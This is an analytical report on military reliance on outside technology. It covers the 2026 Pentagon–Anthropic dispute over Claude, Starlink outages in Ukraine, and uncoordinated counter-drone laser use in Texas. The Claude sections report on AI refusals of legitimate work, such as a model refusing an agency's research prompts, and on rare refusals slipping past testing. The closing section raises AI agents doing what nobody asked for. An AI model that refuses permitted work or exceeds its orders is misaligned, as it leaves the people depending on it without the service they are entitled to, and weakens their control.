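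Refusals are harder to escape because they are part of the model's weights. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal is at least easy to notice, and the user can rephrase the request, try another model or do the work by hand. The harm depends on how much time the user has. If a model refuses one request in 1,000 and a headquarters sends it 5,000 a day, staff will meet about five refusals a day. Most will delay them by a few minutes, but a refusal while missiles are heading for the base could lead to deaths.

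An installed model does not change with use, and the supplier cannot alter it remotely. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with established baselines and with people's answers. Such tests can miss rare faults. A model that wrongly refuses one request in 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 3,000) of completing 3,000 test prompts without refusing any. Testers would be even less likely to find a fault triggered only by a particular phrase, unless they happened to use that phrase. Both limits apply to tests of any company's models.

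Anthropic could not switch off an installed copy of Claude, and NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, now bars suppliers from disabling systems. Anthropic could still refuse to provide later versions or send engineers, so the installed model would gradually become outdated. A network failure has a much faster effect, because a ship that loses its satellite link also loses access to any model that runs in a data centre ashore, even if every supplier is willing to help.

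### From top-secret clearance to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence but banned the two uses that later caused the dispute.

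That autumn, during talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

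On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products from contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

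Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. They drew on a memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

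On 9 March Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the other. In the California case, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a limited financial loss to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's access to vital AI during a war.

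Former officials and contractors told the BBC that Pentagon staff used Claude throughout the dispute for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. This suggests that the Pentagon had no replacement ready. It does not prove that the Pentagon's fears were insincere, because removing a doubtful tool in the first week of a war can be more dangerous than keeping it.

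### The arguments about reliance

The government's central argument is that a commander cannot rely on a tool that may refuse to work during an operation. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour partway through one. The government later stopped claiming that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model, and argued instead that the company might secretly train its moral and political views into a future model.

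Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation.

The idea of such a call understandably alarmed the Pentagon. Suppose armed boats and drones attack a port together, and the defenders let software choose the order of targets because no human can keep up. It isn't obvious whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and the commander has no time to ask a company's lawyers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that this uncertainty arises whenever a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that the company may criticise the government or decline its business. The argument is also constitutional, since voters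 can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI can reveal things about Americans that existing law was not written to address, so surveillance can be lawful and still violate people's rights. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Before the designations, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

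The government's argument about training is stronger than its argument about remote control, because a model keeps its trained refusals when it is installed on a classified network. But every company that might replace Anthropic also trains its models. Replacing Claude would make a refusal during an operation less likely only if the new models refuse less often, and no public test compares the models on military work.

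Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a contractual limit that the supplier cannot monitor gives little protection in a secret programme, where a breach may never be discovered. The limit was probably useful because it gave Pentagon lawyers a reason to object, and gave Anthropic grounds to withhold later models if it learned of a breach.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The designation that Anthropic challenged in California rested on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin struck the designation down. She held that the section deals with covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had not shown he had considered milder measures, such as buying from another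 supplier. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one, rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Act covers the risk that such a person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product.

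The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's petition. On that reading, training a model in a way that could limit military operations counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the judges: Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during a battle could cost lives. It did not find that Anthropic had acted maliciously, or dispute Lin's conclusion that it had not.

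Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent. The disagreement is largely about the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. Sabotage and malicious functions both involve bad intent, so "manipulate" arguably does too. If so, "any person" extends the law to more people but not to more kinds of conduct. The majority read the phrase more broadly and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

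The statutes' wording explains why the courts disagreed about risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin relied on Michael's memo, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on the timing of the punishment, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. It also excused the lack of advance notice, partly because the war was about to begin.

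Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far the majority's reasoning extends. A logistics company can also disrupt an operation by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without protection, and a cloud provider can do so by threatening to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If both are supply-chain risks, the Pentagon can blacklist almost any supplier that insists on conditions. The threat of blacklisting might make suppliers more compliant, but it could also discourage them from reporting that a product is unsafe for a particular use.

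The ruling affects contractors less than Hegseth's original order would have. Mondaq advises that contractors need to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that a ban on using it for a Pentagon contract does not necessarily cover the rest of their business. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs before it can apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe.

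On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

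### What it cost to replace Claude

In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and about five weeks after the original deadline.

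The BBC's sources contradict part of Michael's account. They said staff were still using Claude in the last week of September, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Perhaps Maven's main functions had moved off Claude while some teams kept older tools that used it. Michael had reason to present the move as nearly complete, and some of the BBC's sources may have been describing what they saw months earlier.

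Testing probably caused part of the delay, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers have to examine every new model before staff can use it on classified data. Engineers then have to connect it to the databases and programs built around its predecessor. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products they sell to the government. CSET's Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

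A replacement model also makes different mistakes. Suppose two models sort 1,000 intelligence reports a day into relevant and irrelevant, and each gets 100 wrong. Depending on how many mistakes they share, they could disagree about anywhere from none to 200 of the reports, even though both are 90 per cent accurate. An analyst who had learned that the old model missed reports about fuel trucks will keep looking for that fault and may overlook a new one. Her trust in the old model is no guide to how far she should trust its successor, so units should expect to retrain experienced staff as well as beginners.

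Michael says Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own policy, though, and users' preferences don't show which model makes fewer mistakes. Another official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official blamed the difference on features missing from GenAI.mil, such as a connection to email, so it is weak evidence of which company has the best model. A model's usefulness depends heavily on the software around it, which also makes the model expensive to replace.

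The Pentagon could change models because Maven itself kept running. Losing Maven would be much worse, because the people who knew how to run the older systems it replaced will move on or forget. A 20-person targeting cell like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercise would have to do by hand work that took more than 2,000 people in 2003. Some allies also use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, and they have no say in American disputes with suppliers.

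### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. It connects command posts, artillery units and drone crews. SpaceX runs Starlink as a live service, unlike an installed language model, and can switch it on or off by area.

In September 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea. Starlink coverage had never been on there, and Elon Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had ordered SpaceX engineers to turn the coverage off, but later corrected this. The result was the same for the drone crews, but refusing to support a new kind of attack is different from cutting off an army in mid-operation.

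SpaceX may also have cut off Starlink service during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. In July 2025 Joey Roulette and two other Reuters journalists reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown over parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022, and that at least 100 terminals lost service. They cited three people familiar with the order. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The clearest example of an outage came on 24 July 2025, when a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Ukraine's drone commander said the whole front had lost its connection. The outage did not result from anyone's policy, so a better contract or a more sympathetic owner would not have prevented it.

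The Pentagon's fear that a supplier could stop an operation is therefore reasonable for services like Starlink or a chatbot that staff use over the internet. It is much less convincing for a copy of Claude on a classified network, because Anthropic could not reach it. Paying for access also has limits. The Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine in 2023, which gave it contractual rights against SpaceX, but those rights could not keep the satellites working on 24 July.

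### Ways to reduce dependence

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, because any company may fall behind its rivals. A second supplier helps most if its model is already tested, installed and in regular use on the same network. Otherwise, even with a second contract, the Pentagon still faces months of work if it loses the first model.

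The benefit of having more than one supplier also depends on how many weaknesses the suppliers share. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out in a given year. If these chances are independent, the risk of losing both is 0.25 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of an event that stops both at once, such as the failure of a shared data centre, the risk is about nine times as high. Adding a third supplier that uses the same data centre would hardly reduce the risk of losing them all.

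Suppliers may also share objections. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested. A buyer that wants real diversity needs suppliers that use different data centres and, ideally, have different reasons for refusing to cooperate.

A contract could give the government a permanent right to keep and run a copy of a model's weights even if the supplier leaves. The Pentagon already had copies that Anthropic could not shut down, so it would mainly gain the legal right to keep using them, and perhaps to retrain them. To remove unwanted refusals, it would need both the right to retrain and engineers able to do it. A stored copy can keep a headquarters working through a dispute of several months, but it becomes outdated and cannot replace a supplier over a period of years. Every extra copy also gives spies another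 one to steal.

**Open models.** Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No supplier can withdraw such a model from a force that has a copy, and the force can retrain it to stop it refusing legitimate requests. But the weights do not show testers how the model will behave, so they face the same difficulty as with Claude. The force also has to do the maintenance that a supplier would otherwise do. Retraining is risky too, because a model that no longer refuses anything will help staff who ask for something unlawful. For summarising reports or translating intercepts, an open model may be a good reserve even if it is somewhat worse than the best commercial one.

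**Practising without the system** is the only one of the four measures that also helps when the network fails, Maven breaks down or an enemy destroys the data centre. A unit that switches everything off for one day each quarter gives up about 1 per cent of its working days. On those days, it should do real tasks using exported maps and files, and compare its decisions with those it makes when the system is on.

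Even with practice, 20 people cannot do the work of 2,000, so the commander has to decide in advance which targets the staff will handle by hand and how many they can check properly each day. If they can check 30 and the campaign plan is based on 340, the commander needs a version of the plan based on 30, because staff who try to keep up the old pace will skip checks.

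## Using advanced weapons without coordination

In February 2026 the FAA, the civil aviation regulator, twice closed airspace over Texas because of the US military's new counter-drone laser. Nobody has reported a malfunction, and the people who fired the laser believed they were authorised to. But at El Paso the FAA had not agreed to the laser's use, and at Fort Hancock the soldiers did not know whose drone they were shooting at.

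### A party balloon over El Paso

The laser was a LOCUST, made by the American company AeroVironment. It heats one spot on a drone until something fails. The Pentagon lent it to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* reports that soldiers trained CBP personnel to use it, although the soldiers themselves had no authority to shoot down drones in that area. One source said Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the loan.

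CBP personnel fired the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso's airport, at what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. At 11.30 p.m. on 10 February, the FAA ordered the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, closed for ten days, but it lifted the order about eight hours later. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights changed route, according to an Associated Press report in The Texas Tribune.

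News reports disagree about what the laser was fired at. Several news organisations reported that the target was a Mylar party balloon. The Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the laser did not hit a target. A congressional aide told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that CBP had reportedly used the laser against four suspected cartel drones. These accounts may describe different shots, but the agencies have not published a record of the firing.

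Nearly everything known about the loan, the training and the balloon comes from anonymous sources. On the record, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first said that the FAA and the Pentagon had stopped an incursion by cartel drones. Fortune (2026) reported that Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, called the episode "a joint agency task force mission" and said the agencies were still working on communication. Duffy later denied that poor communication had caused the problem, but the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated". Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator and former Army helicopter pilot, made Bedford's remark public in a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate.

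The FAA had known about the laser beforehand. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that FAA officials were assessing the laser's danger to other aircraft. They had warned the Pentagon that they would close the nearby airspace if they did not get enough time and information to finish the assessment. The two sides were due to meet later in February, but CBP fired the laser before then.

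Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that 14 months of coordination had preceded the event. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data it needed for its assessment. Both statements could be true, since the agencies could have coordinated for 14 months without the Pentagon supplying that data. According to Reuters, the FAA agreed to reopen the airspace if the Pentagon postponed further tests until after a safety review.

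### A friendly drone at Fort Hancock

On 26 February, soldiers near Fort Hancock, a border town about 50 miles from El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A Pentagon official, citing an initial assessment, told the Daily Herald that CBP had not notified the military that it was flying a drone in the area.

The Pentagon, the FAA and CBP confirmed in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from any airliner. They did not say who owned it, but members of Congress and unnamed officials did. The FAA widened an existing flight restriction around the town until 24 June, without affecting commercial flights.

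The soldiers had some reason to assume the drone was hostile. Homeland Security detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. Suppose three of every 150 belonged to CBP and the rest to cartels. A crew that treated every unknown drone as a cartel's would be right 98 per cent of the time, but would still shoot at every CBP drone that came within range. The crew needed to know CBP's flight plans, which more practice with the laser would not have taught them.

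### Who could have stopped the shots

| | El Paso | Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the laser | CBP, on loan from the military | The military |
| Who approved its use | Hegseth reportedly approved the loan; nobody has said who approved the shot | Soldiers used the military's counter-drone powers; nobody has named the officer who approved the shot |
| Who knew about other aircraft | The FAA, which controls civil air traffic | CBP's drone operators |
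| Who could have stopped the shot | Hegseth, by delaying the loan, or CBP supervisors | The laser unit's commander, if CBP had called |

At El Paso, the FAA knew the most about the aircraft in danger but could not order CBP to hold fire. It could only keep aircraft away from the beam, which meant closing an airport. The closure came after the shot, so it could protect passengers only from any later shots.

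At Fort Hancock, the soldiers could have held fire but did not know the drone was friendly. CBP's operators knew, but a call after the soldiers had targeted the drone with the laser might have come too late. The operators needed to call before launching the drone, which would have taken a minute or two.

The Pentagon and CBP both told congressional aides they believed they could use the laser without the FAA's prior approval. On the public evidence, nobody fired against orders, so both cases fit uncoordinated use better than unauthorised use. That could change if an investigation finds that CBP's operators had orders to report their flights, or that the law required the FAA to complete its assessment before anyone used the laser at El Paso.

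### Did the FAA have to approve?

Two federal laws give the military and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) separate powers against drones. Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, lets the defence secretary authorise troops and Pentagon employees and contractors to act against drones that threaten certain protected sites. The defence secretary must define such threats in consultation with the transportation secretary. Section 124n of Title 6 gives the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, a similar, limited power to defend their own protected sites.

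Altman explains that CBP was involved in large part because the law limited where and when the military could use the laser. The Pentagon could not fire the weapon there, so it gave it to CBP, which apparently could. Ditlevson's defence of the shot is therefore puzzling. He told senators that section 130i made FAA approval unnecessary, but that section does not let the defence secretary authorise CBP personnel.

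Duckworth replied that the same section requires the Pentagon and the FAA to carry out a "risk-based assessment" of the effect on the airspace before anyone uses the power. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress required agencies to coordinate with the FAA because careless action against drones can endanger aircraft.

Much of the dispute is about the difference between coordination and approval. A duty to coordinate requires the Pentagon to share its data and take part in the assessment, but does not obviously let the FAA forbid a weapon. The Pentagon could therefore be right that it needed no approval and still have broken the law by going ahead before the assessment was finished. The FAA's position also has a problem, because if the Pentagon must wait until the FAA is satisfied, the FAA can block a weapon by never finishing its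 review. The most natural reading is that the two must complete the assessment, after which the Pentagon may go ahead over the FAA's objections and the FAA may close the airspace.

Commanders also had trouble finding out what their own department allowed. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) identified more than 20 internal Pentagon documents on counter-drone weapons in the United States and found that some contradicted one another. It also found that in May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the armed services were keeping separate lists of protected sites, and that the lists did not match. Two officers using different lists could reach opposite conclusions about whether they had authority to defend the same base.

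### Where a missed shot goes

A laser beam that misses a drone keeps going. In Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work*, aerospace researcher Iain Boyd warns that it may hit something else or dazzle a pilot. Even a direct hit can scatter light off a shiny surface, he says, and Mylar balloons are among the shiniest targets.

The Army has not said publicly how far away the laser can injure an eye, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the distance. AeroVironment delivered two vehicles with 20-kilowatt lasers to the Army in December 2025. Safety standards limit prolonged exposure to near-infrared light, the kind such weapons usually emit, to about 50 watts per square metre. A 20-kilowatt beam becomes that weak only when it covers 400 square metres, a circle about 23 metres across. If the beam widens by 10 centimetres every kilometre, it reaches that width after about 225 kilometres.

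Haze would shorten that distance, perhaps by a lot, and many beams would hit the ground or leave the atmosphere before reaching it. But airliners near an airport are much closer. At 10 kilometres the beam would be a metre wide and about 500 times over the limit, or 50 times if haze had removed nine-tenths of the light. An airliner would cross the beam in a few milliseconds, but in clear air the exposure could still be dozens of times over the limit for that length of time. The light is also invisible, so a pilot would not know to look away.

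A stray beam is less likely to damage the aircraft itself, because the laser has to stay on one spot for seconds and an airliner would cross the beam too quickly. The greater danger is that the laser tracks an aircraft by mistake instead of its target. Officials who studied lasers for domestic use in 2024 also worried about satellites and "hikers up on a hill".

Jammers flood the radio frequencies that a drone uses for control or navigation, and may disrupt other receivers on those frequencies. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) lists the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners among the systems at risk. A jammer's signal is 100 times weaker at 10 kilometres than at 1 kilometre, but satellite navigation signals are so faint when they reach the ground that even a weak jammer can drown them out.

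Some defences launch small drones that ram the intruder, and others fire bullets. Both can drop debris on people below, and bullets that miss also fall to the ground. A laser can endanger aircraft behind the target, and a jammer can disrupt nearby users of the same frequencies. A commander therefore has to ask different people for clearance depending on the weapon.

### Weapons spread faster than procedures

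An agency can borrow a laser weapon with a single approval, but its staff then need to learn when not to fire it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Paso Airspace Shutdown Is ‘Case Study’ in Complexity of Counter-Drone Ops*, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that military air-defence units have built deep expertise through years of testing. She doubts that CBP agents had comparable training. She thinks the Pentagon was right to accept some risk by loosening its rules, but that it took on much more by giving the weapon to another agency. No public account covers how long the agents trained or whether they could see civil air traffic on a screen as they fired.

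Every additional user also makes coordination harder. If ten organisations share the same airspace and each has to arrange flights and shots with every other, they need 45 separate arrangements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). An eleventh organisation adds ten more. A shared display reduces this to one connection each, but only if everyone enters their flights. Giving CBP a laser without connecting the agency to such a display adds a user that can endanger all the others without being able to see their flights.

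Counter-drone weapons are quickly gaining users. The Pentagon has given base commanders more authority to use them and opened an online marketplace where units can acquire them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas* (2026). In December 2025 Congress extended the power to take down drones to more law enforcement agencies, including some state and local ones, provided their officers are properly trained. The federal government has given states more than $250 million to prepare for drones, and planned to award the same amount again later in 2026. House Democrats complained that the White House had sidestepped a bipartisan bill that would have trained operators and improved communication among the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA.

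### A German frigate and an American drone

Allied navies have come close to the same accident. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* was in the Red Sea on a European Union mission to protect merchant ships from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew detected a drone they could not identify as friendly. They asked the allied forces in the area, but nobody claimed it, so the crew fired two missiles, both of which failed and fell into the sea. Germany's defence ministry confirmed that the drone had not been hostile, and *Der Spiegel* reported that it was an American MQ-9 Reaper.

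The German crew asked about friendly flights before firing, but asking only helps if the question reaches someone with a complete list, and the Reaper was reportedly flying for a separate American operation. As in the Patriot shootings of 2003, somebody had the information that would have prevented the shot, but the crew did not. The drone survived because both missiles were faulty, so a count of aircraft destroyed would leave out this failure of coordination.

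### The safety agreement

On 7 and 8 March, officials from the FAA and other agencies watched tests of the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testers fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767. Defence officials said it did no damage, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to show that the laser would not fire in those conditions. At one point it shut down unexpectedly because it had picked up the signal of an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles from the range.

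The fuselage test is reassuring about damage to the aircraft's skin, but protecting the pilots' eyes depends on the automatic shut-off. The Albuquerque incident suggests that the shut-off works for airliners that broadcast their position. It might not have saved CBP's drone unless the drone was sending a signal the laser recognised. A Pentagon officer said the system had also held fire for "unknown aircraft", but he did not explain how it distinguishes unknown friendly drones from hostile ones.

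On 10 April the agencies announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) said that the proper controls were in place and that the laser did not "pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Associated Press reported through CKOM that the statement did not describe the safeguards and that Congress had not yet been briefed. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, declined to release the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires a call to air traffic control before each shot or only a shut-off that works without one.

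In November five departments signed a wider memorandum on testing and using counter-drone technology. The FAA is to review proposed systems quickly and may restrict airspace if it thinks they need further safeguards. The signatories did not publish this text either. Hegseth said the use of lasers at the border had shown that they could operate "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". Nobody was hurt in February, but an airport had to close, which undercuts his claim that the two can operate together.

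### More freedom for commanders

Hegseth had loosened the rules before either incident. A policy he signed on 8 December 2025 lets commanders act against drones beyond the base fence and counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a Department of War fact sheet, explains that the department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders flexibility. Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases.

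Permission to fire beyond the fence clearly helps an officer when a drone is watching his base from just outside it. But the further out he may fire, the more likely someone else is using the same airspace. A US official told Altman that the limits on distance are now the weapon's range and the commander's ability to coordinate with local authorities. Range is easy to measure, but poor coordination may not become apparent until something has gone wrong.

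A second memorandum, dated 28 September 2026, deals with how quickly units can get counter-drone equipment into use. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delay in handling requests as an operational risk. Other coverage fills in the details:

- An official who refuses a request must explain the decision in writing and send the explanation to the task force.
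- If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may fire, according to the Pentagon announcement reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the memorandum, as summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, delivering a system does not count as success until operators have the training, policies and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. This principle would have applied to El Paso.

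Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. It tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401. The correction was minor, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). It kept the push for speed, but removed references to a particular deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

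### How much speed is worth

Drones have flown over American bases for days without anyone stopping them, as they did at Langley in Virginia in December 2023. An armed drone flying at 20 metres a second would cross a strip one nautical mile wide in about a minute and a half. A commander who had to telephone Washington in that time would probably lose the base's fuel depot while waiting for an answer.

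But the FAA could have completed most of the clearance it wanted at El Paso before those 90 seconds began. It needed data on the laser, which the Pentagon could have supplied weeks earlier, and it had to assess that weapon at that site only once. The two agencies need time to agree where the laser may point before it arrives, but a crew can then fire within the agreed area without asking again, so clearance adds almost no delay when a drone appears.

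Coordinating with the FAA need not take long. UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems* reports that an FAA official told Reuters the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone measures, and that approval of some police systems could take as little as 24 hours. The 24-hour figure is the FAA's account of its own speed, and it does not show how long the hardest requests took. A new laser beside an airport would probably take longer to approve than a jammer the FAA already knows.

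The case for acting quickly at El Paso was also weak. The Pentagon counts more than 1,000 drone incursions a month along the Mexican border. Most cartel drones carry drugs or watch patrols, and they had been doing so for years. Waiting a few more weeks for the scheduled meeting would have let some of them through, but the harm would have been small compared with hitting an airliner. If intelligence had indicated that a drone was carrying a bomb, firing before the review was finished might have been justified, provided someone first told air traffic control to clear aircraft from the area.

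The soldiers at Fort Hancock hardly faced a choice between speed and clearance, because they could have remained free to fire at once if CBP had announced its flight before launch. In October the FAA temporarily banned unauthorised drone flights at altitudes up to 400 feet in a strip along the whole Mexican border. This should reduce the number of harmless private drones that a crew might shoot down, but government drones will still fly there.

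The new reporting rules may push officials towards speed more than Hegseth's principles do. In his September memorandum, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. But an official who refuses a request must send the task force a signed explanation, while the published descriptions mention no matching report for an approval that leads to an airport closing or a friendly drone being brought down. A cautious official will notice that only refusals attract attention. The task force could correct this by also requiring a report whenever a counter-drone weapon is fired, or nearly fired, at a friendly aircraft.

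## Unapproved software and AI agents that exceed their orders

The people who fired lasers in Texas believed they had permission. But software is easy to use without permission, and a private phone may do a job faster than anything the service provides. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can also do things nobody asked for, even if the user has permission to run them.

### Why personnel use unapproved tools

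When the COVID-19 pandemic began, some Pentagon offices were not ready for everyone to work from home, so staff held meetings on unauthorised video apps and worked on personal laptops and phones. This example is from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), a review of seven earlier investigations. Other personnel chose a messaging app because it looked secure. Encryption protects a message in transit, but it doesn't keep an official record or stop the sender from adding the wrong person to a group.

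Sometimes no official tool is adequate. The Pentagon's chief information officer (CIO) conceded that its systems do not fully meet the needs of American commands that exchange unclassified messages with coalition partners. An officer who urgently needs to tell a Polish colleague that a convoy is late may have to either use a slow approved channel or break the rules by using a forbidden one.

It can also be unclear who has the authority to give permission. The Pentagon's messaging instruction lets the heads of its component organisations approve outside services. An October 2023 memo reserves final approval for the CIO's security chief, but the March 2025 edition of the instruction omits this. The CIO agreed that there is confusion about who can grant a waiver.

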